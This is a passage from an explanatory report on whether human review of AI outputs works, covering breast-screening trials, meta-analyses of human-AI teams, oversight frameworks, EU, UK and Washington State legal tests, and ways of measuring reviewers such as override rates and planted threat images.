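In the NHS study, software replaced the second reader and the rest of the process stayed the same. MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), also used software to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about 7 per cent of the total. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Radiologists decided whom to recall in both groups.

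| | AI-supported group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last two rows come from the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that their rate had not risen by as much as 20 per cent, the limit the researchers had set.

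MASAI's sensitivity looks far better than the NHS study's mainly because its calculation leaves out cancers found at the next screening round. By MASAI's definition, the AI arm in London would have had a sensitivity of about 69 per cent. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because Swedish women attend screening every 18 months to two years, which leaves less time for an interval cancer to appear.

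The radiologists in MASAI rejected many of the software's strongest warnings. The software labelled about the riskiest 1 per cent of mammograms "extra high risk", and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false positive. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need the final decision to keep false positives down. The number of false positives barely rose, which supports their view. But no group in the trial let the software decide alone, so the results cannot show how many cancers the radiologists missed by overruling it.

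The trial shows that people and software together can find more cancers with almost no increase in false recalls and 44 per cent less reading. It can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the scores and marks that radiologists saw. The results come from 16 radiologists, one software product and a country that recalls few women.

### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, the paper expressed each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. In over 95 per cent of the systems,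 a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so nearly all the results concern some form of review.

When people were better than the AI, the two working together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and people with the AI 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone also 73 per cent and people with the AI 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI.

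A rough calculation supports this. If people and the AI made unrelated errors, at least one of them would have been right on about 95 per cent of the bird pictures and 88 per cent of the hotel reviews. Together they could have done better on both tasks, but people judging the hotel reviews could not tell which answer to choose. Human review therefore adds accuracy only when people make different errors from the AI and can tell which answer is right.

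The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. A large overall error is less likely because the findings agree with the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

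These averages do not show that organisations should stop reviewing AI output. Sometimes legal or safety requirements prevent them from using AI alone. The relevant comparison is then with people working alone, and people working with AI usually do better. But as AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks the usual form of review has tended to lower accuracy.

Both analyses suggest that dividing the work between people and AI helps. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided some of the work, whether compared with people alone or with the better of people alone and AI alone. This is only an association, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

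### Which cases to give to people

Kelly and colleagues found that, among women attending mammogram screening for the first time, the software would have recalled 7.1 per cent and detected 10 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader recalled 11.8 per cent and detected 9.2. Among women who had attended before, the software still found the most cancers but also recalled the most women. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports that NHS readers agree less on a woman's first screen, when they have no earlier images for comparison. A screening service might therefore rely more on software for first visits and more on people for later ones, though neither study tested that arrangement.

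The same software can have different effects depending on the cases it handles. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that, in the GEMINI study, using AI for an additional reading found more cancers but raised workload by 6 per cent and recalls by 11.3 per cent. The researchers also modelled arrangements in which AI served as the second reader for some of the mammograms. One would have cut workload by 37 per cent and recalls by 12.2 per cent without missing any cancer that routine screening had found. Another would have cut workload by 44 per cent but missed one of those cancers.

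Software could also clear some mammograms without anyone looking at them. The attraction, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, is that radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images, since more than 99 per cent of screening mammograms show no cancer. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study that tried this with 31,301 women. Software classed some mammograms as low risk and treated them as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, the radiologists' workload was 63.6 per cent lower than with ordinary double reading of the same women, and they found 15.2 per cent more cancers. But recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, which exceeded the study's limit. Mammograms cleared by the software could not lead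 to a recall, so all the recalls came from those the radiologists had read. Removing people from the easy cases therefore did not cause the extra false alarms, and reducing them would have to involve changing how radiologists used the AI on the other cases.

Other researchers are working out more general rules for handing decisions to people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) considers how to assign patients to appointment slots. An algorithm assigns some patients and calculates how many to leave to a person who has better information about whether they will turn up. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) instead divides each case, splitting the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects. It sends only selected aspects to a human and relies on a language model for the others. A reviewer could then spend ten minutes on the one doubtful aspect instead of one minute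 on each.

Both methods need some idea of where the AI is unreliable. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) addresses the case where nobody knows this at the start and people can make only a fixed number of checks. Its algorithm spreads the checks across many tasks, learns from the results which tasks most need human checking, and directs later checks to those tasks.

That learning must continue once the system is in use. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software alongside live screening in 2023, without letting it affect patients, they first used thresholds based on mammograms from 2016. The software recommended recalling 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. After about two weeks, the researchers reset the thresholds. If the software had been acting as second reader,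 arbitrators would have had to review far more false alarms than the services had planned for.

### How many false recalls is one cancer worth?

Arbitration in the AI arm avoided 33 false recalls for each cancer it removed from the recall list. Arbitration was clearly worthwhile, even allowing for the readers' time, if a delayed or missed cancer does as much harm as ten false recalls, but it made things worse if the harm is equal to that of a hundred.

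The ratio also depends on what would happen without arbitration. Neither centre would recall every woman whom either reader flagged. A service could instead follow the software alone, which wrongly flagged 3,124 women in this study. Its sensitivity was 61 per cent, by Kelly and colleagues' figure for the two centres. The table compares the options for the 45,602 women.

| Who is recalled | False recalls | Women with cancer recalled |
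|---|---|---|
| Anyone flagged by the first reader or the software | about 5,300 | about 473 |
| Anyone flagged by the software | about 3,120 | about 440 |
| First reader and software, then arbitration | about 1,440 | about 356 |
| Two human readers, then arbitration | about 1,570 | about 347 |

Compared with following the software alone, arbitration avoided only about 20 false recalls for each additional cancer it missed. Someone who thinks finding a cancer is worth fewer than 20 false recalls should prefer the mixed pair with arbitration. Someone who puts it between 20 and roughly 70 should prefer the software alone, and someone who puts it higher should prefer recalling everyone flagged by either member of the pair. These boundaries are approximate. They overstate the software's accuracy by crediting it with cancers it marked in the wrong place, but they leave out the reading time it would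 save.

A ratio from one setting also doesn't carry over to another. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support they flagged 69 fewer healthy women and 23 fewer women with cancer, a ratio of 3 to 1. If their sensitivity and specificity changed by the same amounts in ordinary screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the lower base rate alone would raise the ratio to about 500 to 1.

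As with the threshold for police alerts, measurement cannot settle how bad each error is. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists the harms of a false recall as anxiety, uncertainty and unnecessary medical procedures, some of them invasive. The harm of a missed cancer ranges from a delay that changes little to a death that earlier treatment would have prevented. Interval cancers are typically more aggressive, so a screening service might reasonably give them more weight than cancers that can be found at the next round without harm from the delay.

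In the NHS study, the research team set the software's threshold using rules, agreed in advance, for balancing sensitivity, specificity and the number of arbitrations. Warren and colleagues expect the staff of each screening centre to agree on the threshold in live use. Two centres with the same software, equally good readers and similar patients could choose different thresholds without either being wrong about the evidence.

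## What makes a review meaningful: conditions and legal tests

The readers who arbitrated mammograms in the NHS study could examine the images themselves, discuss them with a partner and overrule both earlier opinions. Reviewers in other jobs often can't do at least one of these. Researchers have proposed several lists of what a reviewer needs, and legislators have written some of these requirements into law. The lists overlap, but one covers the reviewer, another the whole system and a third the organisation around it.

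### Three accounts of effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and work out what a person needs to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
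- Self-control is being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

An overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. Philosophers commonly treat the first three as the conditions for moral responsibility, so for Sterz and colleagues an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

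Each condition is a matter of degree, and the paper deliberately leaves open how much is enough. The definition can therefore be used in many settings but is hard to apply to a particular case. For example, whether the Sydney passport officers know enough to oversee a face recognition system depends on how many impostors the passport office can tolerate, which the definition does not specify.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts with weapons, over which campaigners and many governments were demanding "meaningful human control". Some thought this phrase more precise than "loop" and more active than "judgment", the word in the US weapons directive, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a human's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes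 on is in the loop but controls very little.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted their theory from one that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed for ordinary actions. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the process include machines, and derive two conditions from this.

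They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and keep doing so if those facts or reasons change. They illustrate the requirement about facts with software trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It was tracking the snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

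The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used the system and properly understood what they were doing. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, someone who acted months earlier may be responsible for a machine's mistake.

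A system can meet both conditions without a reviewer. It may respond to the reasons of its designers or of legislators even when it does not respond to those of its operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can also be under meaningful human control and serve a bad purpose.

Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they distinguish three increasingly demanding forms. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person must notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person must reject wrong outputs and accept right ones so reliably that the person and the system together do better than either alone. Synergy seems to be uncommon, judging by the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. An organisation that promises human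 oversight should therefore say which of the three it expects.

The framework also divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines many cases together and may lead to retraining the software or redesigning the work. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A reviewer works in the first layer and cannot correct failures that require action in the other two.

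### An airport officer without one of the conditions

Suppose software at an airport checkpoint examines X-ray images of 2,000 bags in a shift and marks 60 as possibly containing a knife. Three of them do. An officer looks at each alert and either releases the bag or sends it for a hand search. On a good day she sends the three bags with knives and ten others she cannot rule out, and releases the remaining 47.

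Without the picture, her screen shows only the words "possible knife" and a score. She can still send 13 bags for a search, but if she picks them at random, she will find, on average, fewer than one of the three knives. If she picks the 13 with the highest scores, a higher threshold would have selected the same bags without her.

The picture helps her only if she can interpret it. A knife seen edge-on may look like a thin line, and if nobody tells her what the hand searches found, she will not learn which lines matter. Sterz and colleagues would class both problems as a lack of epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether the information is available, whether the person notices it and whether she interprets it correctly. Their distinction is more useful to a manager, because a better screen makes the information available but may not help her interpret it.

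Now suppose she reads the pictures well, but the conveyor sends every marked bag to be searched whichever button she presses. All 60 passengers wait, and her judgement makes no difference. Sterz and colleagues call a button that has no effect a pseudo-option, and distinguish it from a real option that is merely unattractive. A release button that works only after a supervisor walks over from another lane would probably count as a real option. But Gaube and colleagues also ask whether an intervention is feasible, given the time, effort and cost. With a long queue waiting, the officer would hardly ever call the supervisor, so nearly every marked bag would still be searched.

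People who lose the power to act may also feel they know less. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Feeling less knowledgeable may not mean knowing less, but an officer who believes her answer changes nothing has little reason to study the picture.

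Self-control can fail even when an officer has the picture, the skill and a working button. In the seventh hour without a break, she might press "search" 60 times while thinking about something else. The log would be identical to the one from the broken conveyor, but the remedy would be a rest rather than a repair. The lapse need not be her fault. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight is ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Speed alone does not rule out self-control. They count reflexively hitting the stop button of a robot that is about to injure a worker as a real decision.

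The officer's intentions can be wrong for ordinary reasons. If her manager judges her by the length of the queue, she has a motive to release doubtful bags, and if she releases all 60, three knives reach the departure lounge. Requiring a report on every release would give her the opposite motive. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can make overseers more attentive, but that people may stop overriding a system if only overrides require a report. The airport could ask for a reason for both choices, or for neither. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop someone with ill intent, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

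Other failures would occur however good the officer was. The software may have learned from images in which most of the bags with knives lay in one airport's grey trays, and so respond to the trays. At an airport with different trays, tracking would fail because knives would pass among the 1,940 bags the software leaves unmarked, and the officer would never see them. Sterz and colleagues could also say that she lacks knowledge of those knives and power over them, but that makes a software fault sound like a limitation of hers. Tracking also fails if the airport decides to allow short blades and the software keeps marking them, because the system no longer responds to the reasons of the people who set the rules.

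If a knife gets through because the officer was exhausted, responsibility may trace back to the manager who wrote the rota, or to a supplier who assured the manager that four seconds per alert was enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot whose plane has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check before take-off whether the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. If they did their part badly, they may be responsible. Tracing fails when nobody in the chain understood the system well enough to be answerable for it, and the blame then tends to fall on whoever handled the case last.

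Meaningful review also depends on the rest of the organisation. Suppose the software flags the same model of hairdryer twenty times a shift, and the officer releases it each time. She can correct each alert, but someone has to look at the alerts together to see that the software needs retraining, and someone with authority over the supplier has to insist on it. Adding people also creates problems. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

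### When the law treats a decision as automated

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan would meet that threshold, but a ten-minute bag search probably would not. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

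Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a human takes a real part in the decision, the person affected cannot invoke the rights it gives. Organisations therefore have a reason to put someone in the process, however little that person does. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the automated result without any actual influence on it. To count, the involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

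In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, nobody would be answerable under Article 22 of the GDPR for the score that determined the outcome.

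This ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign off on a decision that a score has determined. But the court gave no figure for "strongly", and the rate at which people follow a score cannot establish how strongly they rely on it. A bank's staff might follow a score 98 times in 100 because they never look at anything else, or because they examine every application and the score is nearly always right.

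### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not qualify.

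The Act also loosens the old rule by letting organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell the person about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, including biometric data that identify someone. The Act makes parallel changes to the rules for police. For many decisions, UK law therefore accepts human review after the decision, and only when the person affected asks for it.

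Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a meaningful review in more detail. Reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They should not apply recommendations routinely, and they need the authority and competence to go against them. The officer with only a score on her screen would fail this test because she has no input data to consider. The officer who presses "search" 60 times would also fail, but an inspector would have to watch her work or analyse her decisions to discover this.

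### Five abilities in the EU's AI Act

Data protection law asks whether a person took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act regulates the system, and requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market, to make oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

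- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Sterz and colleagues compare this list with their four conditions. Understanding the system and its output gives the overseer epistemic access, and being able to override or stop the system gives her causal power. Almost nothing in the list corresponds to fitting intentions, although the Act's fines encourage compliance. The list also omits the system's input. The airport officer needs to know what the scanner can and cannot show, such as that it photographs each bag from a single angle. The requirement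 to understand the system's limitations covers this only indirectly.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the article mentions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) know of no earlier provision of EU law that explicitly named a cognitive bias, and the legislative history hardly explains the choice. They see a risk that providers will satisfy the requirement with a notice telling overseers that the bias exists. They argue that courts and regulators should read the article as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias.

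The Act also makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, when this duty should fall at least partly on the deployer. The bias arises where people use the system, and its causes include workload, fatigue, training and the working environment, which the deployer controls. At the airport, the supplier could design a screen that encourages the officer to look properly at each image, but the manager could cancel the benefit by doubling the number of lanes the officer covers.

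Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider anxious to comply could also go too far and design its system to make overseers doubt the output, so that they reject too much of it. The deployer and the people affected by the decisions would bear the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that one could defend this as a choice to tolerate some human error to keep power from shifting to machines. The defence is weaker when the errors affect patients or passengers who would have preferred the more accurate answer.

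Enforcement is difficult in any case. Proving that automation bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the overseer would have decided without it, and a single decision cannot show that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that traditional compliance testing does not easily fit these requirements. Inspectors can check whether a stop button works much more easily than whether an overseer remains aware of automation bias. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the detail, and Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these refer to current research on how people interact with AI. According to Sterz and colleagues, following the standards gives a provider only a presumption of compliance, so courts will eventually have to decide what "effectively" means.

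The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the law firm Garrigues gives the date as 2 August 2028.

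### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, like the cameras on the police van. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be.

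How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts 14 per cent of false matches and wrongly rejects 6 per cent of true ones, as the Sydney passport officers did. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept only about 2 per cent of the false matches, though at least one would reject nearly 12 per cent of the true ones. If the same lookalikes fooled both, they would still accept 14 per cent. For lookalikes that software has picked out from a large database, the real figure is probably closer to 14 per cent, since both people respond to the same resemblance. Requiring them to check "separately" helps by preventing one from copying the other. But the rule doesn't require either to have any evidence besides the two images, so two people could have confirmed that Angela Lipps looked like the woman on the fake card.

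The two-person rule also has a broad exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Mistaken identifications can lead most directly to detention in these uses. An exception makes sense for a live alert, because the suspect may be gone before a second officer has looked, but it is much harder to justify for a retrospective search, when detectives usually have days to check a match.

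### Washington State's definition

Washington was the first US state to pass a law regulating face recognition, according to Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US*. The law requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that state and local agencies make using face recognition. The Washington State Legislature's *Meaningful human review* (2020) lists these decisions, which include granting or denying housing, insurance, education, employment opportunities, health care and basic necessities such as food and water, as well as decisions in criminal justice.

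Under the definition, a review is meaningful if it is carried out by one or more people who have had the training the law prescribes and have the authority to alter the decision. The training must cover what the software can and cannot do and how to interpret its output. The definition does not require the reviewer to see the images, have enough time or ever disagree with the software. Quartz complains that an agency can use face recognition to deny people basic services as long as a trained person has the power to overturn the result.

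If the same definition applied to baggage scans, the airport officer would meet it in nearly every version of the example, including those where she has no picture, is in the seventh hour of her shift or has a manager who rewards short queues. She would clearly fail only in the version where her release button does not work. The law requires agencies to test the software in operational conditions before they use it for such decisions, but it does not require an equivalent test of the reviewer.

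### Tests of procedure and tests of result

An inspector can apply a test of procedure by reading rotas, training records and screen designs. A test of result requires the inspector to examine the decisions and assess what difference the reviewer made. The table sorts the legal tests into these two types.

| Legal test | What it requires | Procedure or result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the 2018 guidelines | Someone with authority and competence considers all relevant data and has actual influence | Mostly procedure, but "actual influence" concerns the result |
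| The SCHUFA ruling | To fall outside Article 22, the lender must not draw strongly on the score | Result |
| UK Act of 2025 and regulator's guidance | Meaningful involvement, with active weighing of the recommendation | Mostly procedure |
| AI Act, the five abilities | The system and its instructions enable people to understand, override and stop it | Procedure |
| AI Act, the general duty | People can oversee the system effectively, so as to reduce risk | Result, though nobody has yet set a standard |
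| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two competent people separately confirm the match | Procedure |
| Washington State | A trained person has authority to alter the decision | Procedure |

The "result" of a review can mean either that the human influences outcomes or that oversight improves them. The SCHUFA ruling concerns influence, and a reviewer who overturned correct scores at random would have a lot of it. Only the AI Act's general duty concerns improvement. Tests of procedure are easier to enforce and let an organisation know in advance what it must do, but an organisation can pass them with a reviewer who catches no errors.

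### Green's objection

Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight of governments' algorithms can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world that call for such oversight and found two flaws. First, people cannot do what the policies ask of them. They follow wrong advice, override correct advice and don't reliably improve with training or explanations. Second, if reviewers cannot catch the errors, requiring review makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency and its supplier avoid answering for the harm.

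Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the task itself is odd, since organisations often buy a system because it is meant to do better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Working conditions also make the job harder. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that the people who review automated decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule.

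Data protection law gives an example of the second flaw. Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated, so a person loses the right to demand human intervention if a reviewer's involvement satisfies the authorities on paper. Someone refused a loan after a clerk glanced at their score may therefore be worse off than someone refused on the score alone.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. In the first stage, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must justify using one for that decision at all, and must show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. In the second, the public reviews these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only if they are approved. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from critics, who currently have to show that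 a reviewer is failing.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that it would be wrong to dismiss human oversight before settling what makes it effective. They cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline using a risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though overriding the system required a supervisor's approval. The staff also had other information about the families, so they could judge a case without the score. In this study, government agency staff succeeded at the kind of task that Green doubts people can do.

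The wider evidence supports Green's first claim for some tasks and contradicts it for others. Passport officers were no better than the general public at matching faces. But transcriptionists who listened to the recording removed most of the serious errors from dictated notes, and arbitration in the NHS study cleared most of the false recalls, though also some of the true ones. Green's first stage would allow both kinds of review because there is evidence for them. His proposal therefore conflicts more with laws that mandate human review without requiring evidence that it works than with human review itself.

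His second stage is more open to doubt. The public would review the evidence through meetings, consultations or elected bodies, but they may be no better at judging an error rate than the officials who submitted it. Some evidence is also hard to publish, since an airport that disclosed which knives its officers miss would help anyone who wanted to carry one on board. Nor can people who approve a system before adoption anticipate everything. When Google's software ran alongside live breast screening, the researchers had to reset its thresholds after about two weeks. The systemic and compliance layers of Gaube and colleagues are useful here because people in those layers keep checking the system after it is in use.

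Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, and leave open what should happen then. Green says an agency should not rely on oversight in those cases. At the airport, his first stage would require evidence, before the software went into use, that officers can tell knives from hairdryers fast enough to keep up with the queue. If they can't, the airport could still search every marked bag by hand, which would mean 60 searches a shift instead of 13 but would not depend on anyone's reading of an X-ray.

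## How to measure whether a review is real

Green wants agencies to show that human review works before they rely on it. Most organisations instead have a log of who approved what and when, which can look the same whether the reviewer studied every case or none.

### What a log leaves out

An airport officer who pressed "search" 60 times without thinking would leave the same log entries as one who examined every picture and found 60 suspicious bags. A signature shows whose account approved the output, and a timestamp shows when, but both can be recorded without anyone having formed a view of the case.

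Logging overrides solves only part of the problem. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) imagines a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can prove that the override happened, but perhaps not what the clinician saw, which version of the model was running or whether there was still time to intervene. Another contributor replies that some of these facts exist only at that moment, so software must record them then. Police forces that don't keep the AI's first draft of a report have the same difficulty.

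To find out whether a reviewer used the information on the screen, someone has to compare the reviewer's decisions with the right answers, because even a complete record of what was displayed does not show that the reviewer used it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists, which are simple but may not work, with tests of this kind, which take far more resources.

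### Override rates

Suppose reviewers handle 2,000 outputs in a month and override 10, and an audit finds that 80 of the outputs, or 4 per cent, were wrong. Even if every override corrected an error, the reviewers caught only 10 of the 80 errors, or 12.5 per cent. They caught fewer if some overrides rejected correct outputs.

The 4 per cent error rate is usually an estimate too. If the auditors checked 200 outputs and found 8 wrong, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 7.7 per cent, or 41 to 154 errors in the month. The reviewers could then have caught at most 6.5 to 24 per cent of the errors, which is poor even at the upper end.

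Without an audit, we could learn very little from 10 overrides, because the software might have made only 10 mistakes. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That figure alone does not show that the officers deferred to the system. The auditors would also need to know how often VioGén was wrong, and whether the officers departed from its recommendations in those cases.

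A high override rate doesn't prove that a review is real either. Reviewers who overrode 400 of the 2,000 outputs at random would look forty times as vigilant, but on average they would catch 16 of the 80 errors and reject 384 correct outputs.

A count of changes may also miss errors that reviewers notice. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17 per cent) as when it was wrong (21 per cent).

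### Planted errors at airports

Airports make up for the lack of known answers with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. They do this to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). When a screener presses the button for a suspected item, the system immediately shows whether it had added a threat image. If so, she checks the picture again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The added images also make targets less rare, which helps people to spot them, and give screeners the feedback that the Sydney passport officers lacked.

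Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding a real item. Planted images therefore measure a real ability, but they overstate it, since screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than of the planted ones.

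Some planted images are probably too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged about a third unrealistic in some way. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons. These flaws appeared in 8 per cent of the images projected onto a bag and 65 per cent of those projected onto loose items in a tray, so airports could avoid many of the flaws by choosing where to plant the images.

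*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues also used this method on doctors. The doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes, which suggests that missing content is not always harder to notice than wrong content.

### What 30 out of 40 shows

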